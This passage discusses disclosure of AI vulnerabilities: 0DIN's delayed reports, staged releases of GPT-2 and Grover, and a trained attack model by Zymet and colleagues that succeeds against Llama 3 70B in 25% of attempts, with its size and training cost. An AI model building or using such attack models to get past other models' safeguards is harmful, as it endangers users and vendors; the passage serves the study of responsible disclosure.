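Others publish after a delay. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures*, a list of AI vulnerabilities, has 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones. The company offers paying customers "hundreds of days of early access" to the reports that vendors use to patch their systems. A delay protects users if vendors fix the problem in that time. But selling early access gives the company a reason to keep reports private for longer, and the company also has to make sure that no customer is an attacker.

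Delaying a release may not keep a model private for long if others can repeat the work. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019 and released them in stages, two master's students built and published their own version. Grover's developers, whose model generated fake news for research on detecting it, first sent the weights of the larger versions only to researchers who asked by email, then made them public several months later.

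A trained attack model poses a different risk, because it can give its user skills learned from thousands of earlier attempts. Zymet and colleagues recommend that anyone who adapts their system share attack data only with verified safety researchers and check a researcher's institution before handing over trained weights. They do not describe running such checks themselves.

They had reason to be cautious, because a version they trained on Mistral 7B succeeded in 25% of attempts against Llama 3 70B without further training, compared with 9% for random choice. But the simplest version of the network has only about 2,200 parameters, the requests and tactics are public, and a training run takes between 70 and 120 GPU-hours. Vetting who receives the weights could keep them from people who can't train their own, but it would hardly slow down a capable attacker.
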